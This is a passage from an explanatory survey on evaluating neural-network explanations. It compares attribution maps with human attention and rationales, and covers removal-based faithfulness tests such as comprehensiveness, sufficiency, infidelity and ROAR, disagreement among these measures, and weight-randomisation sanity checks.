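Across all the examples, the saliency model agreed with people almost twice as well as the best VQA network did, probably because of centre bias. An artificial map that was brightest in the middle, and the same for every picture and question, had a rank correlation of 0.877 with the saliency model's maps and 0.458 with the human ones. It also agreed with people better than any of the VQA networks did. Das and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the people who wrote the questions, who were looking at the pictures as they wrote and probably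 asked about whatever stood out in the middle.

The researchers then dropped every human map that was positively correlated with the central map. On the remaining examples, the saliency model fell below all the VQA networks.

Part of this reversal follows from how they chose the examples. If we keep only pictures in which people marked places away from the centre, any map that favours the centre has to do badly, so the saliency model's fall is not very informative. The VQA networks' result is more interesting. Their correlation stayed above zero, which suggests their attention followed something besides position, though 0.114 is a weak correlation.

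Das and colleagues concluded that the networks of the time did not seem to be "looking" at the same regions as people. They also noticed that the more accurate network agreed slightly better with people, and suggested that accuracy and agreement might improve together. The evidence for this was weak, because there were only two networks, and one of the three maps from the more accurate network scored below the map from the less accurate one.

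### The human ceiling

*Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes a network trained on VQA-HAT to imitate human maps. It reached 0.668, which is higher than the 0.623 between people that is often called the human ceiling.

This is possible because a single person's map is a noisy reference. Suppose each person's map combines a pattern that everyone shares with independent noise of the same size. If two people's maps have a correlation of *r*, a map of the shared pattern alone has a correlation of √*r* with each of them, because only one of the two maps being compared is noisy. With *r* = 0.623, this gives about 0.79. That figure is rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations and 0.623 is a rank correlation, but it is a better estimate than 0.623 of the highest score a program could reach.

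However, some disagreement reflects real differences between annotators rather than noise. The study of 744 annotators described in the previous section found systematic differences between groups, and averaging their marks would mostly reproduce the largest group's view.

A ceiling also depends on how researchers tested the people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for answers rather than marks. They had 153 people answer questions about 960 pictures, varying how long each picture was visible and whether the question came before or after it. People answered 66.9% correctly when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. When they read the question first and had no time limit, they answered 81.0% correctly and agreed more with one another. Thirteen of twenty models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those with unlimited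 time. Kang and colleagues also checked the reports of 101 VQA benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score and only one of the others stated a time limit.

For maps of human gaze, it also matters whether the person answered correctly. The eye-tracking study *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) separates questions that people or models answered correctly from those they got wrong. It reports that different models, unlike different people, tend to attend to the same distracting regions, a pattern that averaging over all questions would hide.

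### Rationales for text

For text, people highlight words or sentences, called rationales, instead of regions. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) brought together seven datasets with human rationales, from film reviews to reports of medical trials, and proposed common scores for them. They adapted IoU for methods that select whole passages, counting a passage as a match if its overlap with a human rationale exceeds 0.5.

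Methods that give every word a score need another measure. Suppose an annotator has marked "acting" and "superb" in the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb", and a method ranks "superb" first, "drags" second and "acting" third. We gradually lower a threshold to select more words. At each step, precision is the share of selected words that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of marked words that we have selected. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5 after one word, and they are 2/3 and 1 after three. The measure is the area under the curve of precision against recall (AUPRC). Here it is about 0.83 if we average the precision at the two points where a marked word is selected.

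If the words in a long text are ranked at random, the score is roughly the share of words that people marked, so the same score can be good on one dataset and bad on another. On film reviews, a random ranking gave an area of 0.259 and attention weights gave 0.417. On a set of short common-sense questions, a random ranking gave 0.594. Attention weights gave only slightly more, 0.606, and LIME gave less, 0.544.

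On the two datasets with the longest documents, attention weights reached 0.506 and 0.525, against 0.014 and 0.074 for random scores. These high values may be an artefact. If a method gives all words the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two points. At full recall, precision is the share of marked words, and at zero recall, it is 1 by convention. The area under a straight line between these points is about (1 + 0.014) / 2 ≈ 0.51 for one dataset and 0.54 for the other. DeYoung and colleagues' faithfulness tests, which remove words, also showed little difference between these attention weights and random scores.

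Attention weights agreed with people better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME did better on most of the faithfulness tests. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

The instructions given to annotators matter for text as well. In e-SNLI, one of the seven datasets, annotators highlight words to explain why the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When it does neither, they may highlight words only in the second sentence. If a model relied on the first sentence in such a case, a faithful map could not agree with the annotators.

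DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found values from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets for which they had several annotators. Some of these are probably generous, because the researchers often compared each annotator with a majority vote to which that annotator had contributed.

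Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, found much less agreement. Four annotators marked relevant passages in eight datasets, and Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.29 to 0.66. The lowest score was for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions for which DeYoung and colleagues had reported a kappa of 0.62. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different measures and instructions, and only three examples per dataset had marks from all four annotators. Still, the low agreement shows how uncertain a reference made by one or two people can be.

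Tropeano and colleagues used their annotations to study how shrinking a language model by removing attention layers affects explanations. They removed up to 16 layers from each of five models. The maps' agreement with the human marks stayed broadly stable, but the results of faithfulness tests varied substantially.

### Enough for the answer, or needed for it

Workers on VQA-HAT had to leave enough of the picture sharp for someone else to answer the question. Such a region is sufficient for the answer, but it is necessary only if nobody could answer without it. Das and colleagues point out that their maps don't show which regions are necessary. If the cat is sufficient for answering "What animal is in the picture?", then so is any larger region that contains the cat. The smallest sufficient region might be an alternative, but it is hard to define in pixels because people can still recognise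 a cat after many of its pixels are blacked out at random.

This affects agreement scores whenever a picture contains several regions that would each be enough to answer the question. Workers who were asked which game was being played sharpened the area around the player and the racket. A network might instead recognise tennis from the net and the lines on the court. Its map would get a low score, even though the net is also good evidence.

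Text has the same problem. A long film review may state its verdict in five different sentences, and if an annotator marks only two of them, a method that highlights the other three looks completely wrong. DeYoung and colleagues note that human rationales are generally sufficient but don't always include all the evidence, so they hired people to mark all of it in some of the test data.

Human rationales may not even be sufficient for a model to predict accurately. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) judged rationales by how accurately models predict from them. The rationales did well for fact-checking, reading comprehension and full film reviews, but poorly for SST, which contains single sentences from film reviews, and WikiAttack, which contains comments that may include personal attacks.

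### Comparisons with human gaze in 2026

The VQA-HAT figures are for networks that are now ten years old. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with eye tracking and a more controlled set of networks. They recorded the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Of these people, 22 described the whole scene and 27 described what a person in it was paying attention to.

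The researchers trained four networks on the same two tasks, pairing each of two encoders, which process the picture, with each of two decoders, which write the description. The encoders were a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT). The decoders were an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word, and a Transformer, the design behind current language models. The researchers computed the rank correlation between each network's attention weights and each viewer's gaze, and divided it by the correlation between viewers.

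The older LSTM decoders reached 81–89% of the human figure, against 47–74% for the Transformers, even though the selection favored the Transformers. A Transformer computes many sets of attention weights, called heads, side by side, and the researchers used whichever of the 32 heads matched people best. Each LSTM had only one map.

However, the LSTM maps spread their weight almost evenly over about 195 of the picture's 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Rank correlation doesn't measure this difference, because a patch with slightly more than the average weight of 0.005 still ranks above one with slightly less. This can't fully explain the LSTMs' results, since they also scored best on five other measures. But Christian and colleagues acknowledge that diffuse maps may benefit from covering the places people glance at while exploring a new picture, and blurring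 the maps raised the score of every network they had trained.

They also scored maps made without any of these networks, as well as two larger pretrained models, Molmo and Qwen3.5. They repeated the analysis after removing the effect of the centre. Unlike Das and colleagues, they did this statistically and kept all the pictures. The table gives the results as percentages of the human score.

| Map | Person's attention | Same, centre removed | Whole scene | Same, centre removed |
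|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81 | 66 | 83 | 63 |
| CNN and Transformer | 74 | 54 | 61 | 48 |
| ViT and Transformer | 57 | 52 | 48 | 36 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |
| Average gaze on the other 199 pictures | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |

When viewers described the whole scene, the average gaze on other pictures was a better predictor of where they looked than any of the four trained networks. When they described someone's attention, outlines of the people in the picture beat every model, even with the centre removed. Removing the centre also shrank the LSTMs' lead, and Molmo, which uses a Transformer decoder, then scored highest of all the models on both tasks. So the study doesn't show that Transformers in general match human gaze badly. However, the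 researchers had 784 heads to choose from in Molmo, and finding one that resembles human gaze doesn't mean that Molmo's answers depend on it.

The percentages also overstate how well the models do. The correlation between two viewers was only about 0.27 on one task and 0.25 on the other. By the square-root estimate above, a map of the viewers' shared pattern could reach about 0.52 on the first task. The best LSTM map reached 0.24, less than half of that.

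Researchers can now ask a model where it would look instead of extracting a map from inside it. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, did this with Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B on 4,887 scenes. When the models were told to search for an object that was present, maps of the points they named correlated at 0.73 and 0.70 with the gaze of people searching for it, but at only about 0.15 with the gaze of people viewing the same scene freely. This could simply mean that both the people and the models located the object. When the object was absent, the correlations with searching viewers were lower but still positive, at 0.45 and 0.40, which suggests that the models' answers also partly reflect where people expect to find things.

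The points the models named matched human gaze better than maps from the same models' internal attention weights did. But the named points are also an output, like any other answer. A model can predict where a person would look for a bottle without having used those parts of the picture to decide whether a bottle is there.

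## Testing faithfulness by removing parts of the input

A removal test compares a map with the model's behavior, whereas an agreement score compares it with people's markings. Testers delete the parts of the input that the map marks as important, run the model again and record how much its output changes. This doesn't require anyone to judge which parts should have mattered, but testers must still decide what to put in the gaps and what change to expect, and those decisions rest on assumptions about how models work.

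### Three assumptions behind the tests

When Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the faithfulness tests in use in 2020, they found three assumptions beneath them, which they set out without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. The assumption also supports a check on explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as the decision tree in Herman's example. Testers run the tree and count how often its answer matches the model's. If the explanation can't make predictions, people can instead guess the model's output from the input and the explanation alone.

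This test fails when we compare the wolf classifier, which relies on snow, with a second classifier that relies on the animal. The two give the same answers if every wolf in the photographs stands in snow and no husky does. A faithful method should explain them differently, but the test would penalize it for doing so. More varied photographs would distinguish these two classifiers, but nobody can test every possible picture, and two programs can give identical answers by different steps.

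The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, testers can change a picture slightly, check that the output stays the same, and treat a large change in the explanation map as a sign of unfaithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure this by the largest change in the map that any sufficiently small change to the input can cause. They also point out that a method can get a perfect score by returning the same map for every input, so a good score doesn't show that a method is faithful. The test may also penalize a faithful method, since a model can switch cues without changing its answer. It is hard to apply to text because words can't be changed by very small amounts.

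The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Removal tests depend on this assumption, which lets testers treat a map as a list of predictions. For example, if a map gives one word the highest score, deleting that word should change the output more than deleting any other. Most difficulties with these tests arise when parts of the input interact.

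### Keeping the rationale, or removing it

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two removal tests for text. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability the model assigns to its predicted answer given the full text *x*. Testers select a rationale *r* and run the model twice more, once on the text without the rationale, *x* \ *r*, and once on the rationale alone. Each time, they measure the probability of the original answer, even if another answer is now more probable.

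comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* \ *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure a loss of confidence. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it takes away input the model relied on. It should have low sufficiency, despite the name, because the model should lose little confidence when given only the rationale.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that this review is positive: "A superb, gripping film from Ana Holt, though the middle drags." Annotators mark "superb" and "gripping". But the model has learned that reviewers usually like Ana Holt's films.

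| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Score without the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "gripping" | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| "Ana Holt" | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |

The director's name scores better on both measures, so it is the more faithful rationale. An agreement score would rank the name lower because it shares no words with what the annotators marked. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* describes this as a contradiction in how researchers evaluate rationales. They treat human rationales as a gold standard, but a method that reproduces them may score poorly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

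If a method scores every word instead of selecting some, testers need to decide how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, so the test depends on human annotations only for this number. Alternatively, they suggest removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results.

The scores depend on the model as well as the rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues also report results for words ranked at random. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the average sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.389 for LIME, 0.487 for random rankings and 0.583 for attention weights. The words with the highest attention weights were therefore less useful to the model than words picked at random.

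Redundant words cause a different problem, because they can make the two tests disagree. Suppose the model gives another review, "Superb acting, brilliant script", a score of 0.90 if it contains "superb" or "brilliant" and 0.50 if it contains neither. Removing either word alone doesn't change the score, so each has a comprehensiveness of 0, as if it played no part. Keeping either word alone doesn't change the score either, so each has a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal. The model's reliance on these words shows up in the removal test only when both are removed and the score drops by 0.40.

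### Scores as predictions

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use a map only to select words. Yeh and colleagues' measure, infidelity, also tests the numbers:

infidelity = E[ ( Σᵢ *I*ᵢφᵢ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)) )² ]

Here φᵢ is the map's score for part *i* of the input, and *I* is a change that testers make to the input. The sum is the drop in output that the map predicts for this change, and *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) is the actual drop. E is the average over all the changes that testers try. Lower values are better.

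In the Ana Holt review, we treat the two words of praise as one part. We set *I*ᵢ to 1 for a part we remove and 0 for a part we keep. Suppose the model's score falls to 0.35 when we remove both the name and the praise. We compare a map that gives the name 0.50 and the praise 0.10 with a more plausible map that gives the name 0.10 and the praise 0.50.

| What we remove | Actual drop | Predicted by the map that favours the name | Predicted by the map that favours the praise |
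|---|---|---|---|
| The name | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The praise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If we average the squared errors over the three removals, infidelity is about 0.001 for the map that gives more weight to the name and 0.11 for the other. No map can reach zero because the name and the praise don't contribute independently. Their separate drops add up to 0.60, but removing both together gives a drop of 0.55.

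Which map does best depends on the changes that testers choose. Yeh and colleagues prove that if testers make a tiny change to one input value at a time, the best map is the gradient. If they remove one part at a time, the best map gives each part the drop caused by removing it. If they remove random groups of parts with a particular weighting, the best map gives the Shapley values. If they replace the whole input at once with a fixed baseline, such as a black picture, any map whose predicted contributions add up to the total drop does equally well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this last check as a separate faithfulness measure and notes that methods designed to add up pass it trivially.

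For photographs, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches. They advise against removing scattered pixels because neighbouring pixels, like the two redundant words, carry nearly the same information.

### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, many researchers use two tests from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores on the map, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted answer against the share of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, the curve should fall steeply, so a small area under it is good. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores pixels in the same order. This curve should rise steeply, so a large area is good.

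Suppose the wolf classifier gives a picture a score of 0.90, and we grey out the picture a quarter at a time. If we follow the snow map, the score drops to 0.30 after the first quarter and to 0.10 after the second, and then stays there. If we follow the animal map, the score drops to 0.80, then 0.70, falls to 0.20 only when we start to cover the snow, and ends at 0.10. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25 for the snow map and 0.55 for the animal map, so the deletion test correctly ranks the snow map higher.

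The two tests don't always favour the same methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that maps with small, sharp peaks do better at deletion, because removing a few decisive pixels makes the score collapse. More diffuse maps do better at insertion, because they also restore secondary evidence that helps the model recognise the object. In the paper's experiments, Petsiuk and colleagues' explanation method did well at insertion, while the paper's new method led at deletion.

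### Inputs unlike any in training

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with many parts greyed out is unlike anything in the network's training data. The score may fall because the network relied on the removed parts, or because it handles such unfamiliar images poorly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

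An unnatural input can also raise a score. Petsiuk and colleagues note that restoring an oval region onto a plain background may lead the classifier to predict a balloon. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps directly for the insertion test and found that even black inputs with no content could produce high confidence. A good insertion score shows that certain pixels are enough to produce the answer, but the network may reach it through different internal steps from those it used on the original picture.

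Someone could exploit the problem to inflate scores on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm that detects whether a text is complete, has lost its rationale, or contains only the rationale, and adjusts the model's output accordingly. On a dataset of medical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. Without the algorithm, the best explanation method had reached only 0.16. The model's score on the task stayed at 58.2.

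#### Choosing a better filler

One response is to fill the removed parts with something less disruptive. Petsiuk and colleagues use blur for insertion because it doesn't create sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often guess what is behind a small blurred patch. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds a general trade-off in which fillers that remove information well also push pictures away from the training data faster. It adds that the insertion test begins with an unnatural picture, so it favours whichever method makes the picture resemble the training data in the fewest steps.

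*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five ways of removing words from text. Each method removed the same random words, so any difference in the model's accuracy had to come from the method. The two that worked best were replacing each word with the special mask token used in these language models' general training, and stopping the network's attention from reaching the word. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did.

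The most natural-looking option, averaging the model's predictions over words that another language model suggests for the gaps, was often more than 10 points worse than the best filler. The suggested words may have added new evidence.

#### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues responded with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Testers make a map for every picture in the training and test sets and replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. They repeat this with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time to average out chance differences. Better maps should produce a larger drop in accuracy.

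On three sets of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by gradient maps, or by two well-known refinements of them, hurt accuracy *less* than removing random pixels. The same three methods had appeared to work when the networks were not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine several noisy gradient maps, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried any information about the answer. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy correctly stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

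However, ROAR tests a different network from the one testers want to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or the rest of the picture may have contained the same information.

This second possibility is a serious problem when a model uses a shortcut. Suppose we remove the snow from all the wolf pictures and retrain. The new classifier can learn to recognise the animal instead, so its accuracy may hardly change. ROAR would then give a low score to a map that correctly showed that the original classifier relied on snow. ROAR measures how much the marked pixels contribute to what any similar network could learn about the answer, which can differ from what the original classifier used.

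The shape of the removed region can also reveal what was in the picture. If a map outlines the wolf exactly, removing those pixels leaves a wolf-shaped hole, which a new network can learn to recognise. A later test called ROAD, described in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), addressed this leak by filling the gaps with estimates based on the rest of the picture, without retraining. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD give better scores to blurry maps. Consistent with this, the method introduced in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) did slightly worse on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps was enough to close the gap.

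#### Training with masked inputs

Hase and colleagues disagree with Hooker and colleagues about why unnatural inputs are a problem. If a particular model's confidence drops when we replace some words, the replacement unambiguously caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would be a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has *learned* from its data. They imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain its output for "superb", testers replace the word with the mask token and compare the scores. But the mask token never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model's score for it depends on its starting weights and other chance features of training. The explanation partly reflects these features as well.

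One proposed remedy is to add a second copy of every training example, with a random 50% to 95% of its words masked and the same correct answer, so that gaps become a normal part of the model's input. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average. It made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words, and nearly erased the differences between ways of filling the gaps.

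It also changed the scores of explanation methods, and in one case their order. The table shows sufficiency, in percentage points, on SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI's sentence pairs come from. Anchors looks for a few words that almost guarantee the prediction, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training (lower is better) | Sufficiency, training with masked inputs |
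|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors looked much better than LIME with ordinary training, and Integrated Gradients looked much worse than both. With masked training, LIME scored best and the other two were close together. Hase and colleagues suggest that good scores are easier to get on ordinarily trained models because unfamiliar inputs can readily push their confidence to 0 or 1.

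This seems the most convincing of the three replies, because testers run the removal test on the same model that they want to explain. But it helps only people who can train the model themselves. An auditor explaining a finished system still has to choose what to put in place of the removed words, and a version retrained with masked inputs might rely on different evidence from the original.

### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

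Even with a perfect filler, the measures could still disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this with a small example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A model has four input features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The researchers compare three maps and treat the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale.

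| Map's scores for the four features | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map is best on one measure. The map with scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is zero. But if we keep only its top two features, the output is 1, the worst result of the three maps.

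Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree because features interact. If every feature added a fixed amount to the output, whatever else was present, comprehensiveness would be the total for the features in the rationale, and sufficiency would be the total for the rest. The two would always add up to the same number, so a rationale that did better on one would also do better on the other. In the table, however, they add up to 33, 28 and 33. If the two measures rank explanations differently, the linearity assumption is false for that input. Infidelity can disagree with them even without interactions, because a map can put the features in the right order but exaggerate their effects.

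Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices, and show that eight existing measures differ only in these choices. The table below lists five of the measures. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model.

| Measure | What testers compare with the full input | What counts as success | How they combine the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | the input after various changes | the map predicts each drop | average squared error |
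| Faithfulness correlation | the input without random groups of features | larger predicted drops go with larger real ones | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | the output falls | one comparison, or an average over sizes |
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | the output stays high | one comparison, or an average over sizes |
| Insertion | the top features, in growing numbers | the output is high | average over sizes |

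Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures assess different things. A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but highlighting a word doesn't specify the claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word is enough to support the prediction. In the review with two words of praise, highlighting only "superb" is wrong on the first reading and right on the second. They conclude that no measure is correct in general, and that testers have to justify their choice by what people will use the explanation for.

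### Choosing a measure by its use

Their main example is credit. In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select these reasons. The method takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant, divides it among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

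Shanklin and colleagues first ask who the reference applicant should be. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application and to help the applicant qualify next time. One example in official guidance is to compare the applicant with those who only just passed. Both the notice's purpose and this example favour a reference close to the borderline. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every factor.

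Their other question is how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice that lists the top two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

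Shanklin and colleagues reject a general rule of ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, because a lender might add a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting just one would change nothing, as with the two redundant words, and the notice would mention neither.

So the purpose of the notice settles the choice of reference but, as the researchers admit, not how to treat interactions. They also leave two of their three choices, what counts as success and how to combine results, for future work. Credit notices have a statute, official guidance and a stated purpose behind them, while most heatmaps have none of these. The researchers are still right to demand that testers state what an explanation is supposed to show. But if the choice of measure depends on the use, developers can pick the measure on which their own method does best, unless they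 have to commit to one before seeing the scores.

Justifying a measure by its use also does little good if the measure is unreliable. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how several faithfulness measures rank explanation methods for models that read documents. One measure had moderate rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others. Infidelity and a measure called monotonicity had no such correlations, and they did not show statistically clear differences between the explanation methods. Their disagreement with the other measures therefore looks more like noise than a different, legitimate idea of faithfulness.

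Infidelity isn't noisy everywhere, however. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a new measure and compares its rankings of four explanation methods with those of older measures, on the same models and data. Across 1,040 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.43 with infidelity and 0.45 with faithfulness correlation. Both are far from zero, but low enough that the choice of measure would often change which method ranked first.

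The amount that testers remove matters too. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that some tests in effect delete more information for one method than for another because the methods spread their scores differently, and it proposes correcting for this. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, note that results also vary with what replaces the removed regions, the shape of those regions and the order of removal. They treat removal tests as complementary evidence of what a model relies on rather than as definitive measures.

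Sufficiency and comprehensiveness have some evidence in their favour. Tropeano and colleagues chose them for their 2026 study of language models because Chan and colleagues had compared them with four other measures in 2022 and found that they favoured more faithful explanations and were quick to compute. According to Shanklin and colleagues, that comparison counted how often each measure rated faithful explanations better than random ones. This is a useful minimum, but the words that annotators marked in the Ana Holt review would probably also be rated better than random words. It is harder to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, and to check whether a measure can do that, testers need a model whose evidence they already know.

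## Testing explanations on altered models and known cues

Testers can set up experiments in which they know part of what a network relied on. They can destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes, or plant a shortcut in the training data, like the snow behind the wolves, and check whether the map marks it. Like removal tests, these experiments don't depend on anyone's opinion of the map.

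### Replacing the learned weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change once that learning is gone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Make a map of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, make a new map of the same picture and compare it with the first.
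3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and compare again.
4. Continue until every weight in the network is random.

In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They measured similarity using, among other measures, rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

They tested an Inception network trained on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient maps changed a great deal, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at one of the network's last layers to mark coarse regions. Guided Backprop also computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps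 together, hardly changed either.

The results were mixed for Integrated Gradients and for a simpler method that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. A bird was still visible in their maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply gradients by something close to the picture, so the picture stays visible even when the gradients are meaningless. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, changed almost at once. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero if the researchers kept the signs, but not if they ignored them. Someone glancing at the maps would probably see the bird without noticing that the signs had changed.

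Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the network had learned nothing useful about zeros.

### Maps that trace edges

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no model and no training data, so it can't explain any model's output. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some attribution maps, especially those of Guided Backprop. An outline of a bird is convincing because a person would have pointed to the bird too. Anyone who already believes the network recognises birds may take the outline as confirmation.

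The researchers analysed a single-layer network to show how edges can appear in a map without any training. The same thing happens in a smaller example, where the input is a row of six pixels with brightness values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. For each pair of neighbours, the network multiplies the left value by −2 and the right value by 1, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. Its output is the total for all pairs.

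Each sum is −1 in the dark stretch and −5 in the bright stretch, so all of these become zero. Only the pair across the step gives a positive sum, −2 + 5 = 3, so only slight changes to that pair's pixels change the output. The gradient map therefore marks only the edge, even though the weights −2 and 1 are arbitrary. With other weights the edge may not show up, but all the pixels inside a flat stretch still have the same gradient, so any contrast in the map must come from edges.

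This suggests using an untrained network as a baseline for agreement scores. If its maps match human annotations as well as the trained network's maps do, the match can't be evidence of anything the trained network has learned.

### How the result depends on the set-up

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures may have determined the outcome. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network relies on it and a random network responds to it too. A method could therefore describe both networks correctly and still return similar maps.

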